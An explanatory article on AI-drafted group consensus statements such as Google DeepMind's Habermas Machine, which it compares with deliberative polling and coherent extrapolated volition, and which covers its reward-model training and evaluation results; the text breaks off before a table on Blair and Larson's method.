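# AI-drafted group consensus statements and what groups would agree to on reflection

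## Background: group statements, considered judgement and extrapolated volition

A group statement is a text written on behalf of a group for its members to endorse or reject. Researchers have recently had AI systems draft such statements from members' written opinions and revise them in response to members' criticisms. The best-studied of these systems is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind tested with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) presents it as a response to known problems with citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen citizens discuss a public question. Assemblies are expensive and slow, they work only with limited numbers of people, and some participants are heard more than others. The Habermas Machine is named after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational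 people would come to agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

Five adults might be asked one of the questions from the experiments, such as whether the voting age should be lowered to 16. Each has five minutes to write a private paragraph giving a position and the reasons for it. The system uses these paragraphs to produce several draft statements. Each member rates how far they agree with each draft (their endorsement) and ranks the drafts from best to worst. A voting rule picks a winner from the rankings. Each member then writes a private critique of the winner, the system produces new drafts from the critiques, and the members rate, rank and choose again. Finally, they say whether they prefer the first winner or the revised one. The round takes about fifteen minutes. Members communicate only with the system and never with one another, an arrangement called caucus mediation.

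A language model drafts the statements. It can write because it has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word. Fine-tuning means training such a model further on examples or ratings from a particular task. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the Habermas Machine contains two fine-tuned models, one that writes candidate statements and one that predicts how much each group member will like them.

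The developers aimed to maximise endorsement, so success means that five people approve a statement on a given day, with whatever they then know about the voting age. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an argument by Palomo Hernández that choices about what to optimise and how to aggregate already contain a view of what deliberation should accomplish. The group's approval that day doesn't show whether the five would approve the same text after a month of reading and argument. Trying to work out what a group would agree to under better conditions can be called collective extrapolation. Two versions of it are much older than the Habermas Machine. Researchers have run one with real people more than 150 times, while the other is only a theoretical proposal.

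### Deliberative polling and considered judgement

James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, came up with deliberative polling in 1988 because he was dissatisfied with ordinary opinion polls. In *Considered Opinions*, Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell complain that few of the people who answer a given poll question have thought much about it. They cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who compared the answers that the same people gave to the same question two years apart. The pattern looked much as if a small share of them had fixed views and a far larger share answered at random. Most citizens also have little reason to think harder, since one person's vote or opinion will hardly ever change an outcome. A deliberative poll tries to find out what the public would think if it had more information and thought harder, rather than what it already thinks.

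The first one, on crime, took place in Manchester in April 1994. Interviewers questioned 869 people from a national random sample, and 301 of them came for the weekend. The organisers supplied balanced briefing materials. The participants then spent a little over ten hours in working sessions, about 40 times as long as a Habermas Machine group spends on a question. They met partly in small groups under trained moderators and partly in larger meetings, where they questioned panels of experts and members of parliament from three parties. At the end they filled in the same questionnaire as at the start.

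Such an event yields a considered judgement, which is the view a person or a public holds after learning about an issue and weighing the arguments. In *Deliberative Public Consultation via Deliberative Polling*, Fishkin wants to know what the public would think should be done if it could consider an issue under good conditions, with accurate evidence for and against each option, extended discussion, and a real chance to ask questions and get answers. In *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, Fishkin and Luskin (2005) set out five demands on the discussion. Arguments should rest on reasonably accurate facts and be met with contrary arguments. People should talk and listen with civility. They should judge an argument on its merits, not by who makes it. Every view that a significant part of the population holds should get attention.

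A deliberative poll ends with confidential questionnaires rather than a group statement. Fishkin uses them because he thinks small groups that must reach a verdict, such as juries, pressure their members to conform. The Habermas Machine also keeps opinions and votes private, so it probably avoids some of that pressure. But its participants vote on a shared text, whereas participants in a deliberative poll answer questions about the policy individually.

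Stanford University records that a sample of the UK public met in central London on 9 and 10 January 2010 for a deliberative poll on political reform, which covered the voting age. According to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, support for votes at 16 rose from 40 to 51 per cent over the weekend. Reflection therefore changed some people's views but produced only a bare majority, well short of a consensus. Support for requiring MPs and civil servants to disclose their communications with lobbyists in full fell from 89 to 59 per cent over the same weekend, which is stronger evidence against treating present approval as a guide to considered judgement.

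A change of opinion does not prove that anyone reflected, since people also drift or follow a confident neighbour. Fishkin and Luskin reply that the participants who finish knowing the most account for a disproportionate share of the net change. Knowledge gains can be large. In a 1999 Australian poll on becoming a republic, the share who knew how the proposal would let a prime minister remove the president rose from 16 to 73 per cent. Fishkin and Luskin also report that opinions polarised in about half of the small groups, which is evidence against the fear that discussion simply drives groups to extremes. This is decent evidence, but it comes from the people who developed the method, and those who learn most in a weekend may well differ from the rest in other ways too. Luskin and his co-authors acknowledge that the 1994 poll was weakened by having no randomly assigned control group. Several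 later polls interviewed a separate random sample for comparison.

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, raise the more basic difficulty that the public's considered judgement belongs to a hypothetical public, better informed than the actual one. They also hold that no collective will exists independently of the procedure that brings it out. If so, a different briefing booklet or set of options might have produced a different considered judgement on the voting age. That seems right, and it limits what anyone can claim from a single poll. The exercise is still useful because the organisers state their conditions, so others can vary them and see how much the result changes.

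### Coherent extrapolated volition

The second version of collective extrapolation comes from speculation about machines far more capable than people. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asks what goal such a machine should be given, and rejects both a fixed list of moral principles and a direct vote. He starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Although Fred's decision is box A, Yudkowsky calls box B his "volition", because Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

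Coherent extrapolated volition extends this to humanity as a whole. It is what people would want under the following conditions:

- They knew more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes.
- They thought better. Yudkowsky's phrase is "thought faster", which he stretches to cover thinking smarter. Someone with an elaborate scheme of ropes and sticks for reaching a banana would, after another week's thought, prefer a simple one.
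- They were more the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve out of a hatred that Fred himself would repudiate if it faded. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.
- They had grown up further together. The extrapolation has to include how people would influence and argue with one another, and not only what each would become alone.
- Their wishes converged. Where they diverge, or where the outcome is too unpredictable, the machine should leave the options open and not act on a guess.

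Two further clauses leave it to people's own wishes which of their desires should count and how to interpret the result.

Convergence in this sense depends on how strong and clear preferences are, not just on how many people hold them. A weak, confused preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent. Preventing something should also take less agreement than bringing it about. Yudkowsky questions these rules in the same essay and says he may drop the whole idea the following year.

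Yudkowsky also grades extrapolations by their distance from the person they start with. At short distance, Fred would readily agree once somebody explained the matter to him. At medium distance, he would first need long education and argument. At long distance, he would find his own volition incomprehensible. Yudkowsky allows only short-distance extrapolation in dealings between human beings, so if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his decision stands.

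A deliberative poll meets a modest part of these conditions. The briefing and the experts supply knowledge, and the weekend supplies some time to think. But ten hours of talk among strangers is very little growing up together, nothing in the programme addresses the people the participants wish they were, and the final questionnaire may well show an evenly divided public. People can hold a deliberative poll, however, whereas Yudkowsky offers no method for computing a volition. Where the method should come, he writes "something complicated". So far, his conditions are useful only as a standard for judging other procedures.

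### Three readings of an endorsed statement

Suppose all five members of the voting-age group mark the revised statement "agree". Their agreement could be explained in at least three ways.

The winning statement may be only the least objectionable one, which wins because few present members reject it, whatever they would think on reflection. For example, a draft might say that young people deserve to be heard and that any change to voting rights needs care. A member who wants votes at 16 and a member who opposes them can both agree with it without giving up anything. High average endorsement is not evidence against this reading, because such a draft would also get it. This reading would be more likely if drafts that answer the question kept losing to drafts that avoid it, if the winner got few last places but also few first places, and if the five members, asked the plain question again,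 divided just as they had before.

A fair compromise is more than that. It gives real weight to each of the views that members now hold, including the minority's. Tessler and his co-authors claim this much for their statements, and rest the claim on measurements of how strongly minority opinions figure in the text. Separate endorsement figures for the majority and the minority would also help, since a good average can hide a discontented few. So would a formal test, but Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, point out that nobody has properly defined what it means for a voting rule to find common ground. They propose a standard from voting theory, the proportional veto core. A coalition may block a text if all its members prefer a large enough share of the alternatives to it, and the bigger the coalition, the smaller the share it needs:

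share of alternatives preferred > 1 − (coalition's share of the group)

Two members of a group of five make up 40 per cent of it, so they can block a draft if they both prefer more than 60 per cent of the alternatives to it. With four drafts, they can do this only if both rank it last. A single member would have to prefer more than 80 per cent of the alternatives, which is impossible with four drafts, so a draft can pass even if one of the five detests it. Chooi and colleagues would therefore apply the test to a very large pool of possible statements, where a single member could block any statement he or she ranks in the bottom fifth.

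None of this requires that anybody know much about the voting age. A compromise between two ill-informed opinions can be perfectly fair.

Reflective agreement is agreement that members would still hold, for reasons they accept, after more information, argument and time. It is the only one of these readings that amounts to collective extrapolation, and a single session can hardly provide the evidence for it. To test for it, researchers could give the five members a balanced briefing and the best case against their statement, then see whether they still endorsed it. It would be a bad sign if support fell mainly among those who had learned most, and the lobbying result from London suggests this might happen with some very popular proposals. Researchers could also ask each member why they agree, since two people who endorse the same sentence may take it to mean opposite things, and then they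 agree on little.

The remaining requirement is time, and the experiment "America in One Room" offers a model for meeting it. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, describes how more than 500 randomly selected American voters deliberated on five national issues over a weekend. The researchers questioned them and a control group after the weekend and again about a year later. The Habermas Machine's developers surveyed their participants immediately before and after the session, so the surveys can't show whether an agreement lasts.

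## What participants know and write before the machine drafts

The Habermas Machine works only from what its participants write, and they write about a question that somebody else has chosen. For the 2024 experiments, Tessler and colleagues wrote 175 sample questions and used a language model to generate 10,000 more like them. They reviewed these for safety, ethics, clarity and potential to start a varied discussion, and kept about 5,500. They did this partly to avoid questions likely to draw offensive replies, which makes sense because the system can't moderate what people say. The review may also have removed some of the subjects on which agreement is most needed. It can't have been very strict, though, because one trial, a virtual citizens' assembly, covered immigration, Brexit and the prison population.

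The form of the questions is probably a bigger limitation. "Should we lower the voting age to 16?" contains only one proposal. Revel and Pénigaud object that ordinary and deliberative polls both make people choose among fixed options, although most policy problems are open-ended. The Habermas Machine partly meets this objection because people answer in their own words. One member can write that the voting age matters less than how schools teach politics. But the other four have probably written about the voting age, so the draft will most likely be about that too.

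### Five minutes of private writing

Participants had to write between 10 and 200 words in their five minutes, and the average was 65. An invented opinion of exactly that length might read:

> I think sixteen is too young. Most people that age still live with their parents and have never paid a bill, and I would have voted the way my dad did. But I see that they have to live longest with decisions about housing and climate. If schools taught politics properly, I might change my mind, as long as the change started with local elections.

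Participants typically gave both a position and a justification, as this writer does. The paragraph also contains a concession and a condition, which ticking a box marked "disagree" would not record. The paragraph is much weaker as evidence about the voting age, because the claim about bills is a guess. The writer also doesn't mention that Scotland had let 16-year-olds vote in elections to its own parliament since 2016, so there was already some experience to learn from. If none of the five members knew this, they would not learn it from the procedure, because the developers supplied no briefing or experts and the Habermas Machine does not check facts.

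Five opinions of average length come to about 325 words. In the experiment that compared the Habermas Machine with human mediators, the machine's statements averaged 126 words, more than a third of that. A group statement therefore has room for most of the main points members raise, and is limited instead by how little they have had the chance to say or find out.

Besides easing the pressure to conform, writing in private may make people more candid. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues point out that the machine will not think less of anyone for holding a view. Shy and confident members also get the same 200 words, whereas in a meeting a confident member may talk for most of the hour. Participants could still exaggerate in private to pull the draft their way, and equal space doesn't help much if the system interprets some people's writing less accurately than others'.

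The drawback of writing alone is that nobody can respond. Another member might have asked the writer what teaching politics "properly" would involve, or pointed out that many 16-year-olds have jobs. Tessler and colleagues put more weight on the loss of the trust, empathy and reciprocity that people build by talking face to face, but the lack of challenge seems more serious for the content of the opinions. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) summarises a theory by the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber that human reasoning evolved mainly for producing and judging arguments with other people. People who reason alone meet no opposition, so they tend to collect support for what they already believe. If that is right, five minutes alone is a poor way to form an opinion, though it may be a good way to record one. Members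 do later see some of each other's reasons in the group statement, but only those that the machine has chosen and reworded.

### The information phase that the experiments left out

Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls try to inform people before asking what they think. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, set up in 2016, heard testimony from a range of experts. The virtual citizens' assembly that Google DeepMind ran in April and May 2023 had no such stage. Its 200 participants, a representative sample of the UK population, gave their opinions over three weekly one-hour sessions. The developers say they left the stage out deliberately because they wanted to study how to combine opinions fairly, not how good the opinions were.

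"America in One Room", the American deliberative poll that followed up its participants a year later, gives an idea of how much this may matter. In September 2019, 526 registered voters met in Dallas to discuss 47 policy proposals (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021, *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*). Their briefing gave the strongest evidence-based arguments for and against each proposal, and experts with opposing views checked it. The groups could also question panels of experts and send questions to neutral fact-checkers. Participants and a control group of 844 people rated every proposal before and after the event, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

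| Proposal | Republicans, before → after | Democrats, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 7.1 → 4.7 | 3.3 → 2.4 |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return legally | 7.9 → 5.3 | 3.3 → 2.4 |
| Keep protecting people brought to the US illegally as children | 4.6 → 6.1 | 8.7 → 9.3 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal of large investments in infrastructure and renewable energy | 3.5 → 3.0 | 8.1 → 7.9 |
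| Tax capital gains like wages | 4.6 → 4.6 | 6.4 → 6.5 |

The share of Republicans who wanted fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 per cent, while the control group's views on such questions hardly moved. If a mediator had asked a group of these Republicans for a joint statement on refugees when they arrived on the Thursday, they would probably have endorsed a cut in numbers, which most of them would no longer have supported by Sunday. Even a statement that accurately reflected what they wrote on the Thursday would have missed this change, which is about as large as the one on lobbying in London.

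The last two rows of the table suggest that information does not always produce agreement. Republicans ended the weekend slightly more opposed to the Green New Deal than before, and neither party moved much on capital gains. On some questions, an information phase would not make a shared statement easier to write, and might make it harder by giving members better reasons to disagree.

It is less clear which part of the weekend changed people's minds. Fishkin and his co-authors say that when other deliberative polls tested the parts separately, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. But Li and colleagues cite a study of citizens' juries by Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer, in which attitudes shifted more while jurors were gathering information and reflecting than during formal discussion. If that result is typical, the developers of the Habermas Machine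 could improve it by keeping private writing and adding a good information phase before it. If Fishkin is right, a booklet would achieve little unless people also talked it over. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, since jurors who gather information do more than read a booklet.

*The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* offers some further evidence that facts matter when people do discuss them. It reports on a 2021 online deliberative poll about climate and energy, with 962 participants in 104 video groups and a control group of 661. Participants' views changed significantly on 66 of 72 propositions. People who came to agree more with four factual statements about climate change also tended to move further towards supporting climate action, and the link was stronger among participants than in the control group. This is only a correlation, and changing their minds about policy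 could equally have made people more willing to accept the factual statements. The poll also combined briefings and expert panels with an automated moderator, so an information phase can evidently be added even when software runs the discussion.

A fair objection to briefing participants is that whoever writes the briefing gains power over the result. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 poll of 503 people in the United States and India on how companies should build and deploy AI agents. Companies that make such agents, including Meta and Cohere, were partners in the project. Academics and civil society organisations checked the briefing for balance, and some of them also sat on the expert panels. That is a sensible safeguard, but participants still had to trust that it had worked. The Habermas Machine avoids the problem because its participants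 get no briefing. Tessler and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that attempts to raise the quality of deliberation can slide into "cooking the books". But leaving people with whatever they last read or heard is hardly neutral either, and organisers can at least publish a briefing for others to criticise.

### A chatbot that helps people reflect

People also need help thinking, and Li and colleagues tested a simple way to provide it. Manon Revel, one of the senior authors, had earlier proposed with Pénigaud an "AI Reflector", which would get people to examine their own views and would then summarise the group's views. The experiment covered only the self-examination.

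The 1,173 participants, all in the United States, each read a short neutral primer on one of three policies. These were ending federal funding for public broadcasters, making people work, study or volunteer to keep Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), and letting police use live facial recognition in public. Each participant then spent seven minutes in one of these ways:

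- Talking to a chatbot (128 groups). Its instructions were to help people state their view, separate what they knew from what they were assuming, and consider how an opponent might reason. It was not to persuade, praise or teach. If someone asked for a fact, it suggested looking it up.
- Reflecting alone in writing (132 groups), with the same questions as prompts.
- Watching an unrelated video (131 groups).

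Afterwards they discussed the policy by text message for ten minutes, in groups of three and without AI. Li and colleagues scored the discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists based on Habermas's ideas about good argument. It measures how fully people justify their claims, whether they appeal to the common good, how much they respect groups, demands and counterarguments, whether they try to build consensus, and how much they engage with the conversation. A language model scored each relevant message, and a group's score was the average over its messages.

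Groups that had used the chatbot scored higher than groups that had watched the video (d = 0.31) and groups that had reflected alone (d = 0.27). Here, d is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. An effect of 0.31 is small to moderate. 62 per cent of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the chatbot had no effect. The gain came from groups whose members disagreed at the start, and the chatbot made no detectable difference in groups whose members started on the same side.

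Writing alone did not detectably improve the discussion. This result is unfavourable to the Habermas Machine, because the writing condition is the closest to its own input stage and in some ways more generous. Participants had a primer to read, a prompt to consider the other side, and seven minutes rather than the Habermas Machine's five. Those who wrote alone also took slightly more extreme positions than those who watched the video (d = 0.14), as Mercier and Sperber's theory would predict, and rated their own understanding of the policy lower (d = −0.20). The lower rating may be a good sign, since people often overestimate how well they understand a policy until they try to explain it. Both effects are small and come from exploratory comparisons, so they are weak evidence, but they give no support to the idea that a few minutes of solitary writing will turn a first reaction into a considered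 opinion.

The same language model, Google's Gemma 4, acted as the chatbot and scored the discussions, so it might have given higher scores to ways of writing that people had just picked up from it. Li and colleagues found its scores reliable when they compared them with those of a second model and with human judgements of 108 messages, which reduces this risk but doesn't quite remove it.

The more important limit is that the index measures how people argue, not whether they are right. Li and colleagues quote a high-scoring message claiming that searching footage after a crime, with a warrant, does the same job as scanning crowds live. The message is specific, reasoned and fair to the other side. But a later search cannot stop a wanted person who is walking past the camera now, so the claim is at least doubtful. Better-argued opinions may still be mistaken, and this chatbot was instructed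 not to correct them.

The chatbot also made little difference to how much people's opinions changed overall. Between the first survey and the last, people moved by 0.73 points on a seven-point scale after using the chatbot, 0.76 after writing alone and 0.79 after watching the video. Li and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the chatbot did not steer people, but it also means that the chatbot did not lead them to change their minds more in the end. The timing did differ between the groups. During the seven minutes, 30 per cent of chatbot users changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23 per cent of those who wrote and 17 per cent of those who watched the video.

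When members reconsider their views could matter a good deal for the Habermas Machine, which collects opinions before members have heard from one another. Changes of mind before the writing task can be reflected in the first draft, while later ones have to wait for the critiques. Putting the chatbot before the five-minute writing task might therefore give the machine more carefully considered opinions. This is a guess, because nobody in the experiment drafted or voted on a group statement.

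### How much better informed a statement can be

A group statement can be better informed than any single opinion behind it. One of the five members may teach 16-year-olds, another may have voted at 16 in Scotland, and a third may have counted ballots. A draft can combine what they know, but without outside help it cannot contain more than the five know between them. Tessler and colleagues accept that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. They reply that other democratic procedures have the same weakness, and that citizens' assemblies rest on the same faith in free and fair deliberation. The comparison holds for elections but not very well for citizens' assemblies, whose organisers work hard to inform members first. The developers more or less concede this when they recommend using the Habermas Machine only within a larger deliberative process.

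A draft may also fail to reflect what the members know between them. The machine picks drafts by how much it predicts members will agree with them, so accuracy helps a draft only if members care about it and can recognise it. Suppose four of the five members believe that no country lets 16-year-olds vote, and the fifth knows that some do. A draft that omits the subject, or even repeats the mistake, could well be chosen over one that corrects it.

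The language model could in principle supply what the members lack, since its training text will have included far more about voting ages than five people are likely to have read. But it can get facts wrong, and members would have no easy way to check a claim that none of them had made. It would also be odd for a group statement's main reasons to come from outside the group. It seems better to introduce new material before people write, when they can still argue with it. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) offers some support for this. It reports two experiments in which small groups discussed AI in healthcare for ten minutes while a bot put forward arguments they had missed. The bot widened the range of arguments even when people knew it was an AI, though this does not necessarily make the arguments more accurate.

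In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues suggest going further, with an AI "expert on tap" that would answer each participant's questions from vetted sources, or a coach that would help people put their views into words. They note that a system that builds rapport with people individually could also manipulate them. But these tools would at least leave the thinking to the participants, unlike schemes in which AI agents deliberate on people's behalf.

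With the 2024 input stage, a group's statement can be at best about as well informed as its members' pooled knowledge allows. Researchers could find out how much this matters by giving half the groups a vetted briefing and a session with opposing experts before they write, and comparing the statements each half endorses. If the statements were much the same, the missing information phase would be a minor fault. The refugee results from Dallas suggest that they would differ, at least on questions where people have mostly heard one side.

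## How drafts are written and approval is predicted

The five members' written opinions go to the Habermas Machine's two models, a generator that writes the drafts and a personalised reward model that predicts approval. Both are fine-tuned versions of Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind introduced in 2022. The generator has 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the reward model has 1.4 billion.

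### From five opinions to four statements

The generator receives the question and all the opinions, and writes 16 drafts. The drafts differ because a language model chooses each word partly at random. The reward model then scores each pairing of an opinion with a draft, so five members and 16 drafts give 80 scores. These scores produce a predicted ranking of the drafts for each member, and a voting rule called the Schulze method combines the five rankings to pick a winner. Tessler and colleagues call this a simulated election because the members haven't voted yet.

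According to *habermas machine*, an explainer on the web forum LessWrong that draws on the supplement to the 2024 paper, the system goes through these steps four times, which gives the members four statements to rank. That makes 64 drafts, 60 of which the system eliminates using only predicted votes.

Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, object that such methods give the language model a new form of agenda control, because nobody can see which parts of the opinions it emphasised. The worry is reasonable, since Tessler and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their system prevented only exact duplicates and did nothing to make the drafts cover a range of positions. If all the drafts on the voting age opposed votes at 16, the group could not choose one in favour under any voting rule.

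A draft can also contain ideas that no member had. The LessWrong explainer describes a group that discussed whether voting should be compulsory. The winning first statement proposed that the government invest in raising turnout without coercion, an idea none of the members had suggested. They were free to reject it, and it may well have been a good compromise. But it is hard to know how much their approval meant, since the idea was new to them and they had not discussed it.

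The developers trained the generator on statements that earlier participants had rated as high in quality. The training data came from 2,473 people in 578 groups and covered 1,630 questions. The developers asked participants to rate quality separately from agreement, judging the argument regardless of their own opinion. The generator therefore learns mainly to write well-made statements, and the system relies on the simulated election to find one that the group will like.

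### What the reward model learns to predict

During data collection, participants ranked several statements, and the developers broke each ranking down into pairs. The reward model gives a score r(q, o, s) to a statement s, for a person who wrote opinion o on question q. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning scores into chances of winning a comparison, then gives the probability that this person prefers statement a to statement b:

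P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(q, o, a) − r(q, o, b)])

If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. If a scores one point higher than b, it is 73 per cent, and if a scores two points higher, it is 88 per cent. Training adjusts the parameters to make the choices that people really made as probable as possible, which means minimising this sum over all the pairs:

loss = −Σ log P(the statement the person preferred over the other)

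Suppose a participant preferred statement a in a pair. The pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the model had given that choice a 73 per cent chance, and 1.31 if it had given only 27 per cent. A secondary part of the training teaches the model to predict whether people rated a statement as high in quality.

The formula contains a question, an opinion, two statements and the choice the person made within minutes of writing the opinion. It does not include what the person would choose after being briefed, hearing an argument or thinking for a month. The training target therefore favours present approval wherever it differs from considered judgement. Suppose a participant opposes votes at 16 and ranks a cautious draft first, but would have ranked it last after hearing how votes at 16 had worked in Scotland. Only the first ranking enters the training data, so a model that predicted the later one would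 be penalised.

The problem is the data used to fit the formula. Researchers could fit the same formula to opinions collected before a deliberative weekend and rankings collected after it. The scores would then estimate what people who start with a given opinion tend to prefer after deliberating. That would be closer to collective extrapolation, though it would still be a guess about one person based on the behaviour of others. It would also be expensive, because the Habermas Machine's training data came from more than 2,000 participants and a deliberative poll typically has a few hundred, so matching it would take several polls.

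### The 2022 precursor

Most of this design comes from Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. They recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom, in 746 groups, and asked them questions such as whether to lower the speed limit on roads. Participants wrote their opinions in five minutes and then rated draft statements for agreement and quality, each on a seven-point scale. There were no critiques or revisions. Participants were told not to look anything up and could not paste text into the answer box. These were sensible ways to get people's own opinions, but they also meant that the reward model was trained on ratings from people who had been told not to research the questions.

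Training had two cycles. Chinchilla first wrote statements from instructions alone (prompting). Participants rated the statements, and Bakker and colleagues fine-tuned the generator on those rated high in quality. They ignored agreement at this point to keep a variety of positions among the drafts. They then trained a reward model on pairs of statements that the same person had rated more than one point apart, and repeated the cycle with the improved models. The second cycle used 10,434 pairs, and its reward model also had 70 billion parameters. The finished system wrote 16 drafts and chose the one with the highest average predicted agreement. The 2024 system used a voting rule instead.

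In one published example, which Bakker and colleagues picked at random from the questions that divided a group, three participants disagreed about speed limits. Two thought the limits were mostly fine, though one of them wanted some of the lower limits reduced and better enforced. The third wanted lower limits because of pollution, fuel use and deaths. The AI-drafted statement was that the present limits are appropriate, that enforcement should be stricter near places such as schools, and that people need educating about the effects of speed on fuel efficiency and pollution. It sides with the majority on the limits, whereas a least objectionable text might have avoided the question. It responds to the third participant's concerns about pollution and fuel use by proposing education instead of the lower limits that participant wanted.

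Bakker and colleagues averaged each group's agreement with each system's statements, then counted how often one system scored higher than another, leaving out ties. The full system beat prompted versions of Chinchilla more than 70 per cent of the time. It also did better when they compared the ratings of each group's least satisfied member, so it did not win simply by pleasing the majority more. In 41 per cent of rounds on questions where members had started on different sides, the system produced at least one statement that everyone at least "somewhat" agreed with.

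Each participant also rated three machine drafts and the opinions written by the other three members of the group. Participants rated their favourite draft above their favourite opinion 65 per cent of the time, and 59.5 per cent of the time on topics absent from the training data. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the drafts were meant to win over the group, while the opinions were written only as personal views.

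In the most informative test, Bakker and colleagues left one or two of the five opinions out of some drafts without telling the members, then had all five rate the result. Members whose opinions were missing agreed with the draft less, by an average of 0.47 points on the seven-point scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73), but rated its quality almost as highly. This is evidence that the system used what members wrote, because leaving people out should have made no difference if it had succeeded by writing pleasant text that anyone would accept. The drop in agreement was small, though, perhaps because another member had said something similar or because much of the text would have suited most people anyway.

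### The comparison with human mediators

In 2024 Tessler and colleagues ran a harder test, comparing the Habermas Machine with people who were trying to write a statement their group would like. They formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one person in each to act as mediator. In each of four rounds, the other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine. Members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 per cent of the time. They also rated the machine's statements higher for quality and endorsed them more strongly, with the odds of a higher endorsement rating 1.36 times as great.

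The mediators' statements averaged 105 words, about 21 fewer than the machine's, and length affected all the measures. Members still endorsed the machine's statements more after the developers controlled for length. But some of the 56 per cent could be due to length, since a longer statement can include more people's points.

The mediators were ordinary participants from the same pool as everyone else, not professionals. They were trained in writing group statements and could earn a bonus of up to about half their base pay. They had only a few minutes for each statement, while the machine could write 16 drafts and discard 15. The experiment also had no critique phase, so mediators couldn't find out what members disliked and try again, which is a large part of what a skilled mediator does. It is fair to conclude that the machine wrote slightly more popular first drafts than motivated amateurs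 did. We can't learn much from the 2024 experiment about how it would compare with an experienced mediator who had an afternoon. Speed may matter more in practice, because the machine can write in seconds what takes a person minutes.

In addition, 155 people who had not taken part in the discussions judged the statements. They rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and more logical. They also thought these statements captured the majority's view better and were less likely to express the writer's own opinion. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly, included the minority's view or were polarising. The paper's opening summary mentions higher ratings for "perceived fairness", which is a generous description of these results, although the machine's statements may have seemed more impartial.

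The judgement about informativeness is probably the most useful of these for understanding what endorsement shows. Outside readers should find a statement empty if it wins by avoiding the issue, and they did not find these empty. That is some evidence, at least in groups of five, against the reading that members endorse whichever statement is least objectionable. It doesn't help show that members would agree on reflection, because nobody asked the outside raters whether members would stand by the statement later.

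### Which parts of the system matter

The developers also ran an ablation study, removing parts of the system to see what each contributed. They tested two parts, the fine-tuning of the generator and the simulated election, with 1,692 participants in 349 groups. In the session that the LessWrong explainer follows, members chose between statements from four versions of the system: one with both parts, one with neither, and two with only one part each. Tessler and colleagues report in their 2026 paper that the simulated election contributed most to high endorsement.

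The 2022 results suggest the opposite. Fine-tuning multiplied the odds of a higher agreement rating by about 1.5, while choosing among 16 drafts multiplied them by only about 1.1. On unfamiliar topics, the two effects were closer, at about 1.4 and 1.3. The 2024 design separates the effects better, because in 2022 Bakker and colleagues had no version that chose among drafts from a generator without fine-tuning. If the 2024 result is right, the machine's success depends more on predicting approval than on writing well, which makes it more important that the approval it predicts is immediate rather than given on reflection.

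*habermas machine* describes a test of whether Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger and newer Google model than Chinchilla, could make these predictions without special training. The developers gave Gemini a question and one person's opinion and obtained rankings in two ways, by asking for a ranking directly and by ordering the statements by the probability Gemini assigned to their wording. Both methods did better than chance but clearly worse than the 1.4-billion-parameter reward model. Tessler and colleagues attribute this mainly to the small model's training on people's actual preferences. Size does help when other things are equal. In 2022 the full system beat a fine-tuned version with 1.4 billion parameters 59 per cent of the time, but that small version beat the prompted 70-billion-parameter model about 75 per cent of the time.

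Work with later models has found much the same. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), 4,500 Americans each wrote an opinion and rated a machine-written summary of other people's opinions on how well it represented their own view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether it was suitable for making policy. A small model trained on these ratings matched people's ratings with an average correlation of about 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The best prompted model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached about 0.20. Today's models are far more capable, so the gap may have narrowed, but 0.48 is only a moderate correlation, and it came from a model trained for this task.

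Prediction may be difficult partly because a short paragraph contains too little information about its writer. Blair and Larson tested this with 42 people who had each written an opinion on abortion and rated five statements. They prompted Meta's open 8-billion-parameter Llama model with between a quarter and all of each opinion, then compared the probability it assigned to each statement with the person's rating. The match was weak even with the whole opinion, but it improved steadily with more text. If that holds for other topics, asking members a follow-up question could improve the predictions more than using a bigger model.

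Blair and Larson also propose a different way of writing the statement. Their system does not choose among finished drafts. It builds one text piece by piece, and at each step searches for wording that suits the member who likes the text least. To compare methods they use perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model that has been told to write from one member's point of view. A perplexity of 16 means that the model was on average as unsure of each next piece as if it had to pick among 16 equally likely ones. They took the worst figure in each group and averaged it over three questions from the Habermas Machine's data:

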